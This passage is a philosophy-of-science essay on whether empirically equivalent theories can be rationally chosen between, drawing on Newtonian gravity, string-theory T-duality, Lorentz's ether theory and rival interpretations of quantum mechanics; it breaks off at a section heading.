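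Weatherall shows that whether the force and curved versions of Newtonian gravity are categorically equivalent depends on how we first interpret potentials that differ by a uniform acceleration. If these potentials represent different situations, the two versions are not equivalent. If they represent the same situation, there are extra arrows between the potentials, and the two versions are equivalent. *Hume's dictum as a guide to ontology* upholds this equivalence even under its stricter test.

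Weatherall says that the first option is closer to how physicists have traditionally thought about Newtonian gravity, but leans towards the second. One reason is that the first leads to contradictions in a universe that matter fills evenly. In such a universe Poisson's equation has the solution

φ = (2πGρ/3) |x − c|²

for any point c, and every body accelerates towards c at 4πGρ/3 times its distance from it. Choose units in which 4πGρ/3 is 1, and put two bodies on a line at 2 and 5. If c is at 0, their accelerations are −2 and −5. If c is at 2, they are 0 and −3. Evenly spread matter has no centre, so nothing favours one value of c, and different ways of adding up the pull of all the matter give different answers. But the bodies accelerate towards each other at 3 in both cases, and changing c changes φ only by a constant and a term of the form b·x. On the second option, these are all descriptions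 of one situation, so there is nothing to contradict.

The problem disappears if all matter lies in a limited region and gravity fades to nothing far away. Then b must be zero, and Weatherall notes that the force and curved versions are equivalent even by a stricter criterion, that their models match one to one. But a physicist who makes these assumptions excludes the universe full of matter without arguing against it.

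If the two versions are one theory, it is not obvious what to say about the shape of spacetime. Every model of the force version has a flat spacetime, but on the second option, equivalent models differ on which bodies are unaccelerated. They do not differ on which bodies are rotating, and that is enough to explain Newton's bucket. Weatherall concludes that a flat description and a curved one can represent the same world equally well. This conclusion depends on the details of Newtonian gravity, so it is not Reichenbach's conventionalism. Weatherall sees good reason to think that general relativity is not equivalent in this way to any theory with a flat spacetime.

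Someone certain that flat and curved spacetimes are always different will reject the criterion instead. Weatherall grants that this position is probably tenable, but objects that our best theories are the best guide to which distinctions make sense.

### A large circle and a small one

The two forms of Newtonian gravity agree about how far apart things are, but string theory, an attempt at a quantum theory of gravity, has pairs of formulations that disagree even about that. The theory's basic objects are tiny strings instead of point particles, and it requires more than three dimensions of space. Physicists usually suppose the extra dimensions are rolled up too small to notice.

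Suppose that one of them is a circle of radius R. A string can travel round the circle, and because quantum mechanics requires a whole number n of wavelengths to fit into the circumference, its momentum is n/R (in units where Planck's constant divided by 2π and the speed of light are both 1). A string can also wrap round the circle w times, like a rubber band round a pipe. Stretching it takes energy in proportion to its length, which comes to wR/α′, where the constant α′ sets the string's tension. De Haro and Cinti (2026), in *Dualities in Physics*, give the formula for the string's mass M in units where α′ is 1. With α′ put back, it is

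M² = (n/R)² + (wR/α′)² + oscillations

where the last term comes from the string's vibrations. Now replace R with α′/R and swap n and w. The first term becomes (wR/α′)², the second becomes (n/R)², and the total is the same. With α′ equal to 1, the contributions to M² are as follows.

| State of the string | Circle of radius 2 | Circle of radius ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Travels with n = 1, not wrapped | ¼ | 4 |
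| Wrapped once, not travelling | 4 | ¼ |

Both circles give the same list of masses and differ only in which state has which mass. De Haro and Cinti report that the match extends to all other quantities. Physicists call this T-duality. A duality is an exact translation between two theories that preserves their states, quantities and laws. T-duality depends on strings, because a point particle cannot wrap round a circle. With particles alone, the table would have only its first row, and experimenters could tell the two circles apart.

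In 1989 Robert Brandenberger and Cumrun Vafa described a thought experiment suggesting that any measurement of the circle would show a large one, whichever radius the theory gives. The table indicates why. Light states take the least energy to produce, so experimenters would naturally use them as probes. On the small circle the lightest states are wrapped strings, which have the same masses as strings travelling round a circle of radius 2.

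The philosopher Nick Huggett argues from this that the rolled-up dimension in the equations is not part of physical space. De Haro and Cinti restate his argument in terms of what the two descriptions share, which includes the existence of an extra dimension but not its size. The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield disagrees. According to Weatherall, Butterfield holds that R and 1/R are different radii, so the two theories make incompatible claims about the world even though one translates into the other.

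Unlike absolute velocity, the size of the circle is partly observable. Circles of radius 2 and 3 give different masses, so people could tell them apart. Only the choice between R and α′/R makes no observable difference. A physicist could therefore deny that there is a fact about which of these two is the true radius and still believe in a measurable size, such as R + α′/R, which is the same for both. Leibniz's principle would favour this view. But De Haro and Cinti point out that T-duality belongs to an approximation that works when strings interact weakly, and that applying it to stronger interactions is an extrapolation. A more complete theory might distinguish the two radii.

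### Can mathematics show that two theories mean the same?

Butterfield's objection is an instance of a more general one. The mathematics that describes a grain of pollen drifting in water also describes stock prices. We can translate one theory into the other by replacing "position" with "price", but they are not the same theory. In 1982, Lawrence Sklar argued against Glymour's criterion on the grounds that physical theories have interpretations.

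Defenders of formal criteria reply that they also require the same predictions, which rules out the pollen and the prices. *Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?* (2024) notes that nearly all work on these criteria includes this condition, so the criteria are not "purely" formal. But the condition doesn't distinguish the theories in van Fraassen's family. If we add the drift v to every situation that TN(0) allows, we get the situations that TN(v) allows, and this preserves everything observable and all the relations between situations. TN(0) and TN(v) are therefore categorically equivalent, even if every arrow has to preserve absolute velocity. Newton could have accepted the mathematics and still believed only one of the two theories.

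Teitel (2021) argues in *What Theoretical Equivalence Could Not Be* that mathematics alone never shows that two theories mean the same, because people can use any sentence or equation to represent almost anything. For example, a community could use English as we do, except that writing a sentence in a certain font negates it. Similarly, some physicists working on relativity count intervals of time as positive and intervals of space as negative, and others do the reverse. We know from how they use the signs that they don't disagree about the world.

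Teitel is right that a proof about equations needs a further premise about what the equations represent, but it is less clear how much this damages the formal criteria. According to the abstract of *A Middle Way on Theoretical Equivalence*, people can make any formalism represent anything by stipulation, but scientists have good reasons for choosing one over another. Dewar (2023), in *Interpretation and equivalence; or, equivalence and interpretation*, describes a widespread picture on which philosophers give equations meaning from outside, as if interpreting foreign literature. If a term instead gets part of its meaning from its role in the equations, a match between two theories' equations is some evidence, though not proof, that they mean the same.

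In 2014 Kevin Coffey argued that two theories are equivalent if they have the same interpretation, and that formal results matter only when they affect how we interpret a theory. His view explains why philosophers who agree about Trautman's theorem can disagree about whether the two forms of Newtonian gravity are one theory. But Weatherall replies that it may only postpone the problem, because people can express one interpretation in different ways, so we would still need to know when two interpretations are the same.

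De Haro and Cinti require both that the theories be duals and that their matching terms refer to the same features of the world. The second requirement is necessary because of cases like the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. An exact duality connects the grid at a high temperature with the grid at a low temperature, even though these are different physical states.

De Haro and Cinti defend the first requirement with the example of a philosopher who declares that the letter E stands for the theory of everything. Even if E has the right interpretation, nobody can use it to calculate the half-life of carbon-14. The example shows that a physical theory needs some mathematics, but not that two formulations of one theory need exactly matching mathematics. In electromagnetism, the potentials and fields match exactly only after somebody decides to treat all the potentials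 for one field as the same. So even the formal half of their criterion can depend on what a physicist has already decided to treat as surplus.

### What the criteria can decide

No criterion proposed so far can settle these disputes without a prior judgment about which differences are real. Newtonian gravity is the clearest case, since under Weatherall's theorem the two formulations are equivalent if a uniform acceleration is surplus and inequivalent if it is not. In the other cases, someone has to judge whether a gauge transformation, or the choice between radius R and radius α′/R, makes a real difference.

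The criteria can still show whether such a judgment is consistent and how much it must count as surplus. Suppose a physicist decides that adding k(x² − y²) to the potential also makes no real difference. Poisson's equation still holds, because ∇² of the added term is zero. But the term adds an acceleration of −2kx along x and 2ky along y, so for positive k a cloud of dust would become narrower along x and longer along y. This effect is observable, and the added term also changes the curvature of spacetime, so no arrow that preserves the observations can connect the two potentials. The force and curved versions are equivalent only if a uniform acceleration counts as surplus and differences like this one do not.

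Someone who agrees that a uniform acceleration is surplus therefore has little reason to treat the two versions as rivals. But a physicist who thinks that every body in the universe has a true but undetectable acceleration can accept the theorem and still deny that the versions are equivalent. The theorem doesn't rule out undetectable accelerations, so defenders of the identical rivals response need a separate argument against them, such as one from Leibniz's principle, to persuade this physicist.

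## Can one of two equivalent theories be better supported than the other?

If TN(0) and TN(v) are different theories, a physicist who wants to believe either of them needs a reason. According to step 2 of the arbitrariness argument, there can be no such reason, because only observable consequences bear on truth and the two theories share them all. Laudan and Leplin attack this step in the second half of their 1991 article, arguing that a theory's consequences can fail to support it and that evidence can support a theory without being one of its consequences.

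### Evidence and consequences

In one of their examples, a television preacher claims that reading scripture brings on puberty in boys. He cites as evidence 1,000 boys in Lynchburg, Virginia, who had to read scripture for nine years from the age of seven. By sixteen, all had reached puberty. The preacher's hypothesis implies this result, but the result doesn't support it, because the boys would have reached puberty anyway.

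A result that was almost certain beforehand barely raises the probability of any theory that entails it. The preacher's study therefore shows that not every consequence of a theory is evidence for it, but it doesn't help us separate two theories with the same consequences. For that, a result would have to support one theory and not the other, for instance because somebody had adjusted the second theory to fit it. Worrall argues in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* that a rival which merely fits the same data need not be equally well supported, but such a rival is only data equivalent, meaning that it need not share all the first theory's consequences.

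The more useful half of the argument is that evidence can support a claim that doesn't imply it. According to the theory of continental drift, every region of the earth's surface used to lie at a different latitude and longitude. It follows that every region used to have a different climate, and that the magnetism of old iron-bearing rocks should line up differently with the earth's magnetic pole from that of recent ones. In the 1950s and 1960s geologists found impressive evidence of this difference in magnetism. The evidence supported the theory of drift, and therefore the claim about past climates, although that claim implies nothing about magnetism.

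Laudan and Leplin generalise from this. Suppose that hypotheses H₁ and H₂ have the same observable consequences, and that a broader theory T entails H₁ but not H₂. T also predicts something else, e, which turns out to be true. Then e supports T and, through T, H₁, but not H₂.

This argument relies on the principle that whatever supports a theory also supports what the theory entails, which is not true in general. Learning that a card is black doubles the probability that it is the ace of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26, but the probability that it is an ace stays at 1/13. The argument still works if the evidence is strong enough, because a theory can't be more probable than anything it entails. If T entails H₁ and e raises the probability of T to 0.9, then H₁ has a probability of at least 0.9, and any H₂ that contradicts H₁ has a probability of at most 0.1.

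So step 2 is false if we apply it to hypotheses one at a time. A critic can reply by comparing the broader theories that contain them. Let T* be a theory that agrees with T about everything observable but contains H₂ in place of H₁. T* also predicts e, so e doesn't favor T over T*. T* may be as contrived as the rivals that Kukla's recipes produce, but someone who rejects it for that reason is appealing to something other than its predictions.

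In Newton's case nobody has a well-supported broader theory which entails that the solar system is at rest. Laudan and Leplin imagine what one might look like. Suppose physicists come to believe that absolute motion creates a particle called the "bason", so that the number of basons reveals the absolute velocity of the universe. Someone who insists that the universe is at rest could reply that motion creates antibasons, which destroy basons, and that we find basons because the universe isn't moving. Both theories then allow for the particles, but the defender of rest has to set the number of basons to match what is observed. Laudan and Leplin count that as a disadvantage even though the predictions are the same.

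The disadvantage is rather small. The believer in motion gets the value of v by counting basons, so each side has fitted one number to one observation. The disadvantage would be greater if one theory accounted for many facts with a single assumption and its rival needed a separate assumption for each. Many physicists make roughly this objection to Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether.

### Lorentz's rods and Einstein's

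Lorentz, a Dutch physicist, held that light and other electromagnetic fields are states of an ether that is everywhere at rest. A charge that moves through the ether has a flattened electric field. Lorentz supposed that the forces between molecules change with motion in the same way, so that a moving rod settles into a shorter length. At speed v it shrinks by the factor

√(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At 0.6 of the speed of light this is √(1 − 0.36), or 0.8, so a metre rod becomes 80 centimetres long. Einstein's special relativity gives the same figure.

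The two theories still disagree about what is happening. According to Lorentz, only motion through the ether shortens a rod. According to Einstein, there is no ether, and when two observers pass each other, each finds the other's rod shortened and neither is more correct.

This looks like something an experiment could settle. Suppose that a metre rod rests in the ether and an observer flies past it at 0.6 of the speed of light. If Lorentz is right, her own ruler has shrunk to 0.8 of its length, so we might expect her to measure the rod at 1/0.8, or 1.25 metres. But she has to note the positions of both ends at the same moment, and for that she needs two clocks that agree. She sets them with light signals, on the assumption that light travels equally fast in both directions relative to her. In Lorentz's theory this assumption is wrong, and as a result she notes the far end of the rod 2 nanoseconds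 after the near end. In that time her ruler moves 0.36 metres along the rod. That leaves 0.64 metres for her to measure, and on her shrunken ruler this reads

0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8 metres

which is what Einstein's theory predicts. As Norton notes, a suitably adjusted version of Lorentz's theory agrees with special relativity on everything that anyone can observe about moving rods and clocks.

Lorentz's theory is weakest in its account of how motion shortens rods and slows clocks. To match Einstein's predictions, Lorentz has to assume that every kind of force responds to motion exactly as electricity does, including forces he didn't know about. Electrical forces alone don't hold all matter together, and if rods held together by some other force kept their full length, an observer could detect her motion through the ether by comparing two rods of different materials. The assumption must also cover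 the weak nuclear force, which makes unstable particles called muons decay. A muon at rest lasts 2.2 microseconds on average, and one moving at 0.6 of the speed of light lasts 2.2/0.8, or 2.75 microseconds, as a slowed clock would suggest.

Laws that keep the same form for all steadily moving observers are called Lorentz invariant. The historian of physics Michel Janssen argues in *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution* (2002) that in Lorentz's theory it is an unexplained coincidence that all laws have this property. In special relativity, they all have it because of the structure of spacetime, which Hermann Minkowski described in 1908. If every clock in a house is eleven minutes slow, we suspect that somebody set them all by the same slow watch. Janssen thinks the case for Einstein rests on this kind of inference, from a striking coincidence to a common origin.

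Suppose that, given an ether, each of three other forces had one chance in ten of behaving like electricity, independently of the others. The probability that all three do so would be one in a thousand. Lorentz's theory must assume this coincidence to make the same predictions as Einstein's, so its probability is low before any evidence comes in. But a follower of Lorentz can deny that the forces are independent. Perhaps all forces must obey one general law, and the ether is only what fields are made of.

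Others doubt that spacetime explains anything here. In 2005 the philosopher Harvey Brown argued that the laws governing the matter in rods must ultimately explain why the rods shrink. On his approach, spacetime has Minkowski's structure because the laws are Lorentz invariant, not the other way round. *How to be a realist about Minkowski spacetime without believing in magical explanations* also disputes that spacetime explains the laws. It objects that the kind of explanation Janssen seems to have in mind, in which a physical fact is an instance of a general structure, is too neutral about what exists to rule out Brown's account.

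If Brown is right, Einstein's followers have to accept the shared invariance of all laws as a basic fact, much as Lorentz's do. They would still have the advantage of not believing in a state of rest that nobody can identify. Yet physicists can't simply cut that state out of Lorentz's theory and keep the rest. Bradley (2019), in *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz*, argues against Norton that the state of rest is not surplus structure, because Lorentz explains a rod's contraction by its motion through the ether. Anyone who removes the ether has to explain the contraction in some other way.

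Acuña (2013), in *On the Empirical Equivalence Between Special Relativity and Lorentz's Ether Theory*, thinks that virtues such as simplicity can't objectively decide between the two theories, but that evidence can, even though their predictions are identical. Acuña and Dieks (2013), in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, are more cautious about Laudan and Leplin's argument. They agree that it works for Lorentz and Einstein, but conclude that it shows only that scientists have tools that may eventually decide between equivalent theories.

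General relativity is an obvious candidate for the broader theory that Laudan and Leplin's argument requires. It agrees with special relativity in small regions of spacetime, and it has support from evidence unrelated to shrinking rods, such as the orbit of Mercury. But someone could add an undetectable state of rest to general relativity too, and Mercury's orbit would support both versions. To reject the addition, a physicist needs a general argument against adding claims that don't affect a theory's predictions.

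### What probability can show

Such an argument exists, and it doesn't depend on any preference for simplicity. Although shared evidence can't change the ratio of two theories' probabilities, logic puts a limit on where the ratio can begin. If N is a theory and A is some further claim, then

P(N and A) ≤ P(N)

because every way for N and A both to be true is a way for N to be true.

Let N be Newton's theory with absolute space but no particular value of v, and suppose someone gives it a probability of 0.25. If she spreads this evenly over 1,000 possible velocities, each gets 0.00025, so N is 1,000 times as probable as any one of them. New observations that every version predicts won't change this ratio. If she thinks zero is special, she might instead give TN(0) a tenth of the total, or 0.025, but N would still be ten times as probable.

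All of this uses only the rules of probability, so a person who accepts step 2 can accept it, and it gives her a reason not to believe TN(0). However, N is not a rival to TN(0), because anyone who believes TN(0) already believes N. Laudan and Leplin make the same complaint about philosophers who strip a theory down to its observable content and present the result as a competitor. The original theory entails the stripped version, so nobody has to choose between them, only decide how much to believe.

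The argument also doesn't stop at idle claims. "Test tubes behave as if there were molecules" is at least as probable as "there are molecules, and test tubes behave accordingly", because the second entails the first. If we always preferred the more probable of two such claims, we would end up believing almost nothing about unobservable things. A scientific realist who wants to keep molecules needs a reason to run the extra risk. (Molecules do have an advantage over absolute velocity, since chemists use them to derive the predictions.)

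The philosopher Elliott Sober separates two things that people do with Ockham's razor, the rule against positing more than we need. One is to say nothing about the unneeded thing, and the other is to deny that it exists. For absolute rest they come apart as follows. Suppose someone is 40% confident that the relative motions of bodies obey Newton's laws, and divides this between two possibilities:

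| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Relative motions obey Newton's laws (silent about absolute rest) | 0.40 |
| They do, and there is such a thing as absolute rest | 0.25 |
| They do, and there is no such thing | 0.15 |
| They do, and the solar system has one particular velocity out of 1,000 | 0.00025 |

The theory that says nothing about absolute rest must be the most probable of the three, because each of the others implies it. The theory that denies absolute rest has a probability of 0.15, and the theory that asserts it has 0.25. No observation will change the ratio between these two figures. Someone who started with them swapped would be just as consistent with the rules of probability.

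Denial, at 0.15, is 600 times as probable as any single one of the thousand theories in van Fraassen's family. So a physicist with these opinions should think it far more likely that there is no absolute rest than that TN(0) is true, but should still think it most likely of all that the solar system has some absolute velocity.

Asking about 0.15 and 0.25 would be pointless if two theories with equal predictions were always the same theory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* calls the inference from equal predictions to sameness a version of positivism. Someone who wants to deny absolute rest therefore needs a reason to favour denial before any observation. Most people who offer such a reason appeal to explanation, as Spekkens does, or to simplicity.

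### Is simplicity a reason or a taste?

Van Fraassen, like Quine, holds that virtues such as simplicity are pragmatic and therefore give no reason to think that a theory is true. A metro map with straight lines and even spacing is easier to use than an accurate one, but that is no reason to think that the tunnels are straight.

Even people who value simplicity may disagree about what is simple. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, lists five features of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He applies them to the astronomical systems of Copernicus and of Ptolemy, who had put the earth at the centre. Copernicus needed only one circle per planet, rather than Ptolemy's two, to explain roughly why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. But calculating where a planet would be on a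 given night took about as much work in either system. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the day, which explained falling stones by a central earth that did not move. Kuhn concludes that two scientists who accept the same list can still choose different theories.

A more basic worry is that simplicity depends on vocabulary. In the philosopher Nelson Goodman's famous example, an emerald is "grue" if somebody first sees it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody sees it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are grue" looks like a more complicated claim than "all emeralds are green", because we have to explain "grue" by mentioning a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" would have to mention the date to explain "green". (The two claims are not empirically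 equivalent, since they disagree about emeralds that people will first see later.)

Any theory can be short with the right vocabulary. We can subtract one side of each law of physics from the other and square the result. For Newton's second law, this gives (F − ma)², which is zero exactly when the law holds. If we call the sum of the squares for all the laws Ξ, we can write all of physics as the single equation Ξ = 0.

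Computer scientists have a partial answer. It uses the measure that Yudkowsky relies on, the length K(x) of the shortest program that produces a description x. This depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages A and B,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where c is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. It is the same for every x. For very long descriptions c hardly matters. The trouble is that c can be thousands of bits, and rival theories of motion may differ by far less than that.

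How much the choice of language matters depends on which theories we are comparing. In Yudkowsky's example, an absolute velocity takes 60 bits to state. There are 2⁶⁰ such velocities but fewer than 2⁵⁰ programs shorter than 50 bits, so in any language fewer than one in a thousand of the velocities can be described by a program that short. A language can give short descriptions to a few values of v, usually including zero, but not to most of them.

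Between Newton's absolute space and Galilean spacetime, however, the choice of language could easily decide which theory has the shorter description. With a basic word for absolute velocity, a physicist can define acceleration in a few symbols but must describe Galilean spacetime indirectly, as whatever all boosts leave unchanged. With basic words for straight and curved paths through spacetime, a physicist can define acceleration without absolute rest, which has to be added separately. So description length counts against most particular velocities but doesn't settle whether absolute rest exists, a question the probability argument also left open.

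### Simplicity without a favoured language

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, proposes a definition of simplicity that does not depend on how a theory is worded. He grants that people can always write their laws as Ξ = 0, but denies that they can then measure Ξ directly. He says that a single direct measurement always gives a central value and a range around it without gaps. For example, a thermometer can show 20 degrees, give or take one, but not "either about 20 or about 30".

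Grue fails this test. Suppose the cutoff in its definition is midnight, and a jeweller first sees a green emerald at about that time, by a clock that may be a second off. In ordinary terms, her result is one compact range, a narrow band of green and a second or so on either side of midnight. In Goodman's terms, it splits in two, because the stone is grue if she first saw it before midnight and bleen if she first saw it after. She can still work out whether stones are grue, but only from colours and times. Scorzato argues that an instrument that detected grue directly would have to be less precise than the ordinary instruments, or else respond to some new physical quantity that the theory would have to add.

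He then defines the complexity of a theory M as

C(M) = the smallest length of P(M′), over every M′ equivalent to M

where P(M′) is the list of assumptions in a formulation M′. To be equivalent to M, a formulation must be logically equivalent to it and must also allow people to measure the same things with the same precision. This excludes Ξ = 0. If two theories are equally accurate, scientists should drop the more complex one, unless the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in their estimates of complexity.

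The definition improves on counting symbols, but it helps less with absolute velocity than with emeralds. Scorzato's test restricts only quantities that people can measure directly. Nobody can measure absolute velocity in a Newtonian universe, so the test gives no reason to prefer one vocabulary for it over another. TN(0) also adds only one short sentence to Newton's laws. By Scorzato's rule, physicists should keep both theories if their estimates of complexity are too rough to detect that difference.

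He treats the value of simplicity as a working assumption and tests it by asking whether it fits the choices on which scientists broadly agree. He doesn't try to show that simpler theories are more likely to be true, because he thinks that would amount to solving David Hume's problem of why the future should resemble the past, and he considers that hopeless. Van Fraassen could accept the whole proposal and still call simplicity pragmatic.

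### What the virtues do in actual disputes

Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, argues that both sides have misjudged what depends on whether theoretical virtues are signs of truth. Realists try to show that they are, so that the virtues can break ties between theories. She argues that even a successful proof would gain realists little, because rivals in real controversies are taken seriously because they all have some virtues, and one theory almost never has them while the others lack them.

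Lorentz's and Einstein's theories had different advantages. Lorentz's could explain how a moving rod shrinks and included a medium for light waves, while Einstein's was more unified. Even with a proof that theories with such virtues tend to be true, a physicist in 1905 could not have worked out from it which of these advantages mattered more.

Tulodziecki's own proposal, the Epistemic Labour View, is that a virtue counts as a reason connected with knowledge, not merely with convenience, when it contributes to a scientific goal that matters at the time, so it isn't enough for a theory to have the virtue. Whether the virtue contributes is a historical question, and the answer may differ between pairs of theories or between decades. The virtues break only some ties. They also help to separate serious contenders from theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landing, which its defenders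 can make fit the evidence with enough effort.

By this standard, the unity of Einstein's theory probably counts in its favor. Because the theory requires every law to be Lorentz invariant, physicists knew what kind of law to look for when they discovered new forces, and Einstein had a reason to replace Newton's theory of gravity. No theory in van Fraassen's family has helped physicists in a comparable way by assigning one velocity rather than another.

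But Tulodziecki allows a virtue to count in this way even if it has no connection with truth. Her account therefore explains why it was reasonable to work on Einstein's theory, but not why anyone should have stopped believing in the ether.

### Can people revise the standards too?

Quine held that people can revise any belief to protect a theory, even a law of logic. On this view, they can also revise a rule such as "prefer the simpler theory." If a physicist uses that rule to reject absolute rest, a Quinean can ask why she keeps the rule, since someone who gave it up could keep absolute rest. The arbitrary choice would then be between standards rather than theories.

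Laudan replies that Quine confuses what is possible with what is reasonable. Quine's own example is the claim that there are brick houses on Elm Street. Someone who finds none there can save the claim by deciding that "Elm Street" now means Oak Street, or by claiming to have hallucinated. Laudan grants that a person could do this, but sees no argument that doing so would be rational. Quine also considered only the rule that we should reject theories whose predictions fail. To show that the choice between theories is never rational, he would have had to examine the other rules scientists use.

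Being open to revision doesn't make a standard arbitrary either. Laudan and Leplin mention a man who believes that coffee cures colds because his colds go away after he drinks it for several days. Colds also go away without coffee, so medical researchers now compare patients who drink it with patients who don't. They adopted this stricter standard because they had learned that the looser one leads to false conclusions.

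Scorzato thinks we should judge rules for choosing theories as if they were scientific theories themselves. He likes that a preference for concise theories is itself a concise rule, but admits that this is not enough. The rule "Good theories start with the word *Good*" also passes its own test, but it is useless because it doesn't fit the choices scientists actually make.

Scientists can test a preference for simplicity when the simpler theory makes different predictions from its rivals. If simple theories had regularly failed when new data came in, scientists would have had good reason to trust them less. They can't test the preference this way when they use it to reject absolute rest, because a physicist who wrongly denies absolute rest will never make a false prediction as a result.

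## Does quantum mechanics leave a choice that nothing can settle?

Physicists gave up Lorentz's ether long ago, but they still disagree about what exists if quantum mechanics is right. The theory describes an electron, or a whole laboratory, by a wave function, ψ, which changes over time according to Schrödinger's equation. The Born rule turns ψ into probabilities. For example, the chance of finding a particle in a small region is |ψ|² times the region's volume. These rules work extremely well. The disagreement is about what happens during a measurement.

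Suppose a device measures an electron's spin, and its pointer swings left for "up" and right for "down". The electron can be in a superposition, a state that combines the two, such as 0.8 up + 0.6 down. Schrödinger's equation is linear, so it acts on each part of the combination separately, and the measurement ends with

0.8 (up, pointer left) + 0.6 (down, pointer right)

The Born rule gives the pointer a 64% chance of being on the left and a 36% chance of being on the right. But the equation leaves the pointer in a combination of both positions, and people only see one. Textbooks add that ψ "collapses" to one part whenever somebody makes a measurement, but they don't define measurement precisely enough to settle when this happens.

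In *Scientific realism and underdetermination in quantum theory*, Egg and Saatsi (2021) follow Maudlin in presenting the measurement problem as three claims that cannot all be true: the wave function ψ describes a system completely, ψ always obeys a linear equation such as Schrödinger's, and measurements have definite outcomes. The three best-known accounts of quantum mechanics each reject one of these claims.

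| Account | Which claim is false? | What exists? | Where is the pointer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett (1957) | Measurements have definite outcomes | A wave function whose branches amount to many worlds | On the left in some worlds and on the right in others |
| Bohm (1952) | ψ is a complete description | Particles that always have positions, and a wave that guides them | Wherever its particles are |
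| Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, or GRW (1986) | ψ always obeys a linear equation | A wave function that sometimes collapses by itself | On one side, after a random collapse |

Everett's worlds come from a process called decoherence. Once the pointer has disturbed the air and light around it, the two parts of ψ practically stop affecting each other.

### Collapse theories make different predictions

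GRW's theory differs from the other two in some of its predictions. In its original version, each particle collapses at random about once in 10¹⁶ seconds, or 300 million years, to a region about 10⁻⁷ metres across. A lone electron would therefore almost never collapse, but a pointer with 10²³ particles would undergo about ten million collapses a second, and any one of them would put the whole pointer on one side.

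Experimenters now mostly test a later version called continuous spontaneous localisation (CSL), which has the same two parameters, a rate λ and a distance r. According to *Improved bounds on collapse models from rotational noise of LISA Pathfinder* (2025), the strictest tests don't need superpositions. Collapse would constantly jostle matter, so physicists can look for unexplained jitter in an object that little else disturbs, such as the test masses of the LISA Pathfinder spacecraft.

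They can also look for X-rays, because charged particles radiate when something jostles them. *Exploring the Effects of Mass Dependence in Spontaneous Collapse Models* (2025) describes a test that measured the radiation from 44.1 kilograms of germanium. If a value of λ implies more radiation than the detector recorded, that value is wrong. *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb Mediated Squeezing* (2026) gives the predicted emission from an atom as proportional to

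λ (N_p² + N_e) / (r² E)

where N_p and N_e are the numbers of protons and electrons, and E is the energy of the radiation. By this formula, a xenon atom, with 54 of each, should emit 2.8 times as much as a germanium atom, with 32 of each.

The XENONnT experiment limits λ/r² to less than 0.003 per second per square metre. If r is 10⁻⁷ metres, λ must be below 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ per second, less than a third of GRW's original rate. This rules out the original values for the simplest version of CSL. But its defenders can suppose that whatever causes collapse has few high frequencies and so produces fewer X-rays. If it fades out above 1 kiloelectronvolt, for example, the limit from 10-kiloelectronvolt X-rays becomes about a hundred times weaker, and GRW's rate is allowed again.

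An experiment could therefore decide between collapse theories and their rivals, as Foucault's did between the wave and particle theories of light. Everett's and Bohm's theories are better candidates for a pair that agrees on every observation.

### Different paths, same predictions

In Bohm's theory, a particle's velocity depends on the wave at the particle's position:

v = (ħ/m) Im(∇ψ/ψ)

where m is the particle's mass and Im takes the imaginary part. This is the guidance law. Bohm's followers also assume that particles start out spread according to |ψ|², a condition they call quantum equilibrium, and the guidance law then keeps them spread that way. Every measurement ends with something in a position, such as a pointer or ink on paper, so the theory gives the same predictions as the Born rule.

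Deotto and Ghirardi, in *Bohmian Mechanics Revisited*, asked whether this is the only law that would work. If ρ is the density of particles, it changes as they flow from place to place:

∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρv)

Now add j/|ψ|² to the velocity, where j is a flow with zero divergence, which means that as much of it enters every small region as leaves. In equilibrium ρ equals |ψ|², so the total flow becomes ρv + j, and

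∇·(ρv + j) = ∇·(ρv)

The density therefore changes exactly as before. Individual particles take different paths, but the proportion in each place is the same at every moment. Similarly, if skaters fill a round rink evenly, an overhead photograph too blurred to identify anyone looks the same whether they are standing still or all circling the centre.

Under the standard law, for example, the electron in a hydrogen atom's lowest energy state does not move. *Quantum non-equilibrium and relaxation to equilibrium for a class of de Broglie-Bohm-type theories* (2009) discusses a rival law with an extra term for the electron's spin, which arises naturally from Paul Dirac's relativistic equation. Under that law, the electron circles the axis of its spin at up to 2,200 kilometres per second. Both laws give the same chance of finding the electron at any given point.

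There is no such freedom for one particle on a line. A flow with zero divergence then has the same value everywhere, so it must be zero if it vanishes far away. *De Broglie-Bohm Guidance Equations for Arbitrary Hamiltonians* (2008) notes that physicists usually assume it does. In more dimensions the flow can circulate, and infinitely many laws fit. These laws form a family much like van Fraassen's, with j in place of v.

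Bohm's theory also has something like Newton's absolute rest. A particle's velocity can depend on where distant particles are at the same moment, but in relativity, observers moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. The usual remedy is to say that one reference frame gives the true answer, although in equilibrium no experiment could reveal which. *Another 100 Years of Quantum Interpretation?* (2025) quotes the reply that such a frame is natural if relativity is not fundamental. That may be a reason to believe a preferred frame exists, but it doesn't help identify it.

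A defender of the identical rivals response might treat the disputed paths as surplus structure. But if we remove the particles as well as their paths, only the wave is left, which gives us Everett's theory. A Bohmian will object that the particles explain why the pointer is in one place, whereas absolute velocity explained nothing that Galilean spacetime doesn't explain.

### How Bohm's defenders reply

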